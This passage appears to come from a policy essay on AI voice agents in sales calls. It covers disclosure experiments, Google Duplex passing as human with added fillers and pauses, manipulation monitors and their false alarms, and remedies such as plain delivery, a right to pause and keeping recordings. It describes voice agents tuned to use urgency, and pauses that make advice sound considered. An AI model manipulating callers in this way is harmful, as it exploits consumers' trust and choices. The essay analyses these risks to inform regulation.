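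US rules already regulate some aspects of spoken delivery. When a company has to disclose something aloud, the FTC's usual standard requires a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary consumers can easily hear and understand. The agency included this standard in its rule on hidden hotel and ticket fees, which took effect in May 2025. A hotel that rushed through a mandatory fee could therefore break the rule even if it read out every word. But the standard concerns whether callers can understand a disclosure, so it wouldn't apply to asking "Shall I book it?" in an urgent tone.

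### Google Duplex and its "mm-hmm"

The public argument about disclosure began largely in May 2018, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, an AI system, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. When the salon worker asked for a moment, Duplex replied "mm-hmm". It also said "um", and the people who answered didn't seem to realise they were talking to software.

Critics accused Google of deception over Duplex, and within days the company promised to build in disclosure. In demonstrations that summer, Duplex introduced itself as an automated service but still said "um".

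The fillers helped Duplex pass as human, but some also signalled that the system was still processing, as the Google engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias explained. The engineers also sped up replies to simple remarks like "hello?" and sometimes added a delay before answering a complicated sentence, because an instant answer sounded unnatural.

Disclosure dealt with the most serious complaint, since salon workers would now know that a machine was calling. They still wouldn't know which pauses reflected real processing and which Google had added. That probably mattered little when Duplex was booking a haircut, because the salon wanted the booking too. An added pause matters more when a sales agent uses it to make a recommendation sound carefully considered.

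### Does disclosure protect buyers?

The best-known field experiment on disclosure suggests that it can have a large effect. Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or AI. Without disclosure, the AI sold about as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI, purchases fell by 79.7 per cent. If 20 customers in 100 would otherwise have bought, only about four still would.

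Customers were also curter with the AI when it was disclosed, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the system was the same. The fall in sales may mean that disclosure protected people from a loan they didn't need, or that prejudice against machines made them refuse a good one. To find out, researchers would have to follow the customers and check whether those who were told about the AI ended up better off than those who weren't.

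Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing the AI later in the call did less damage to sales. A company that wanted to disclose as little as possible would have a reason to wait until the customer was nearly persuaded. The EU's rule prevents this by requiring disclosure no later than the first interaction.

Another experiment from 2019, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, had people play a repeated game in which both players gained by cooperating. Bots that passed as human were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partners knew they were bots. Disclosure can therefore make a machine less effective at something that benefits both sides.

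Newer evidence casts doubt on whether AI labels generally protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave AI-written policy messages to about 1,600 Americans. They told some readers that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. Most people believed the labels, but the messages persuaded all three groups about equally.

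In the phone trial by Busby and colleagues, the calls changed attitudes even though participants knew they would talk to an AI. But the trial had no comparison group that spoke to an undisclosed AI, so it doesn't show whether disclosure reduced the effect.

These results don't necessarily conflict. In a cold sales call, learning that the caller is a machine gives people an easy reason to hang up. Someone who has agreed to take part in a study will probably stay and listen to the arguments. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2019, so a voice agent that disclosed it was an AI today might lose far fewer sales than Luo's did.

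Requiring voice agents to disclose that they are AI is still justified, whatever the effect on sales. People have a reasonable interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a person, and the notice takes a few seconds. But disclosure shouldn't count as a defence for what the agent does afterwards.

### Telling callers about the tuning

A notice could instead describe how the agent speaks: "This agent changes its tone when you hesitate, and we have tuned it to increase bookings." On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, this notice matters more than one saying that the caller is talking to an AI, because it reveals how the hotel is trying to influence the caller.

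There is indirect evidence on how well it would work to tell callers that a voice AI's delivery has been tuned. Van Zant and Berger, Ziano and Wang, and Salvi and colleagues gave people warnings or explanations, and their results suggest that such a notice would help some callers but leave much of the influence in place.

Disclosure could also make the seller behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A hotel that had warned callers about pressure might likewise feel free to use more of it.

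Disclosure is also hard to time. A caller can easily forget an opening notice five minutes later, and repeating it before every urgent sentence would be absurd. A company could more sensibly publish what it tunes its agent's delivery to achieve and have the agent answer truthfully when a caller asks about it. This would help the average caller less than regulators and journalists, who are also better placed to act on the information.

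### Warnings about vocal manipulation

Feldman (2024), in *The Voice*, warns that AI could let any organisation of moderate means afford vocal influence tailored to individuals. Feldman suggests that a low pitch, a slow tempo and confident intonation could make a political message more credible.

The advice about pitch and intonation fits the laboratory results fairly well, but slow speech usually made speakers sound less confident. Much of the evidence is also about impressions, so it can't be used to predict votes. Feldman gives a better real example, a recording of the US politician Nancy Pelosi that someone slowed down, without changing her words, to make her sound drunk.

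*Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports similar concerns from other researchers. Smit Desai worries that people may trust a voice agent because they feel emotionally connected to it, even if it isn't competent. Michael Twidale points out that people expect a sales pitch on a shopping site but may be less careful elsewhere. The article also claims that designers already use vocal cues to steer choices, but doesn't name a product that does this.

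Twidale recommends educating the public and encouraging designers to be more ethical. Education is cheap and doesn't restrict useful voice features, but the experiments with warnings suggest that knowing about a vocal cue doesn't stop it from influencing listeners.

Feldman's main proposal is a "White Hat AI", which would watch for manipulation and interrupt with a warning. To demonstrate this, Feldman gave GPT-4 a phishing email that hackers had used against a US political campaign. The model flagged it as almost certainly malicious, partly because of its urgency, and the user could then ignore the warning or report the email. Such a system would work better if it understood its user. This raises privacy concerns, so Feldman wants people to be able to turn it off. It should also recognise when people enjoy being manipulated, as when they watch a play, and not interrupt.

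Manipulation would be much harder to detect in phone calls than in that email, which contained a suspicious link. Suppose a detector as accurate as the audio model that Chen and colleagues tested listened to 10,000 calls, of which 100 were manipulative. It would correctly flag 35 calls and wrongly flag 1,782. About 98 per cent of its warnings would be false, so most people would soon turn it off.

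Feldman also suggests building deliberately manipulative models to train and test manipulation detectors, under safeguards like those used for dangerous germs. These models could produce better training data than actors reading film scripts. A model that had learned which tone best persuades a particular listener would be valuable to dishonest sellers, so the safeguards would have to keep them from obtaining it.

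### Plain delivery for terms and payment

A narrower limit would apply only when an agent reads important terms aloud or asks for consent or payment. The agent would have to speak clearly and steadily and treat each option the same way. The FTC's standard for spoken disclosures already covers part of this. European data protection regulators also want companies to present choices about personal data neutrally, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, though they don't set rules for tone of voice.

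This limit applies when a misleading delivery can do the most damage, and lets the agent sound warm during the rest of the call. It also costs little. Reading sixty words of cancellation terms takes 24 seconds at 150 words per minute and 12 seconds at twice that speed. At GPT-Live's price of five cents a minute, the slower reading costs the hotel an extra cent.

The evidence for a benefit is limited. Leschanowsky and colleagues found no reliable effect of speeding up a single option, and they didn't test terms read out quickly.

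A regulator would also have to define "plain". A monotone could be hard to follow, and some callers with hearing loss need slower or louder speech. The rule should therefore allow any change the caller asks for, and the regulator should judge the delivery mainly by whether callers understand it. However neutral it sounded, the hotel's agent has read the terms badly if most callers can't say afterwards what it would cost to cancel.

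### Training on sales

A more ambitious limit would forbid companies from training an agent's delivery to increase sales. The European Commission doesn't propose this, but its warning that systems can learn manipulation through training is the best argument for it.

Such a ban would be easy to get around. Without training anything, a company could test five voices and keep the one that sold the most, as Salient did with its debt collectors. It could also reward the model for customer satisfaction, which might produce a charming agent that sells just as much. Because models like GPT-Live generate words and sound together, a company couldn't easily train one without affecting the other.

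The scale of automated calls is a fair reason to require more testing of a voice agent than of one salesperson, even though human salespeople on commission also learn which pauses help them sell, and nobody forbids it.

The evidence doesn't yet justify a complete ban. Researchers have shown that training can make text models more persuasive, but not that a voice model trained on sales learns a manipulative delivery. For loans, insurance and other expensive products, regulators could instead require companies to compare the agent before and after such training to see whether customers understand less or cancel more. A company that found neither problem could continue.

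### Control over pace and a right to pause

Callers could also have more control over how the agent speaks. The European Commission recommends "appropriate user control" as one safeguard against manipulation, and GPT-Live users can already ask the model to slow down. A setting that carries over between calls would be better, because people who find fast speech hard to follow wouldn't have to ask each time. This would make voice agents more accessible even if delivery has little effect on callers' decisions.

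Letting callers change the voice's tone or pace would offer limited protection against manipulation. A caller who doesn't realise that a tone is influencing them has no reason to change it, and a caller who feels rushed may not think to ask for a slower pace. A plain voice setting could help people who choose it in advance, but they may well be the people who are already most careful.

A right to pause would deal with urgency more directly. A caller could say "I want to think about it", and the agent would have to send the offer in writing and keep it open for, say, an hour. The hurried voice would then matter much less, because the caller would know the room was still available. The pause would also give any short-lived effect of the voice time to fade.

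Consumer law offers precedents for limits. EU law lets member states require the customer's written confirmation before a contract agreed by phone becomes binding. Customers in the EU can also withdraw from most distance purchases within 14 days, but not from hotel bookings for specific dates. In the United States, the FTC's three-day cooling-off rule covers many door-to-door sales but not sales made entirely by phone.

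The hotel would object that some rooms really are about to sell out, and that it could lose a booking by holding one for an hour. Many callers also want to finish quickly. Both objections are reasonable for a cheap or refundable room. They are weaker for large purchases that the customer can't cancel, where an hour's delay does little harm compared with a mistake. Making the pause optional would let callers who have already decided skip it.

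### Keeping the recordings

These limits would be hard to enforce if companies kept only transcripts. EU rules already require investment firms to record calls about clients' orders and generally keep the recordings for five years. In 2024, the FTC extended to five years the time US telemarketers must keep certain records, including their prerecorded messages. An AI agent that speaks differently on every call has no single message to keep, so a similar rule would need to cover the calls themselves.

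Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. A five-minute call takes about 4.8 megabytes as ordinary uncompressed telephone audio with the two speakers on separate channels. A company with 20,000 such calls a day would need less than nine terabytes to keep 90 days of recordings, which fits on one large hard drive. The company should also keep the agent's instructions and the server's timings, so that an auditor can tell a deliberate silence from a slow connection.

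Privacy is a stronger objection, because a recording can reveal a caller's identity, health or money troubles, and someone could use it to clone their voice. For most checks, the company could keep the agent's audio but replace the caller's with a record of when they spoke and a transcript with personal details removed. An auditor could then measure how fast the agent read the cancellation terms and how long the silence lasted after each refusal. But the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had become more urgent because a caller sounded old or frightened. To check for that, a regulator would need full recordings of a small random sample of calls, made with the callers' consent.
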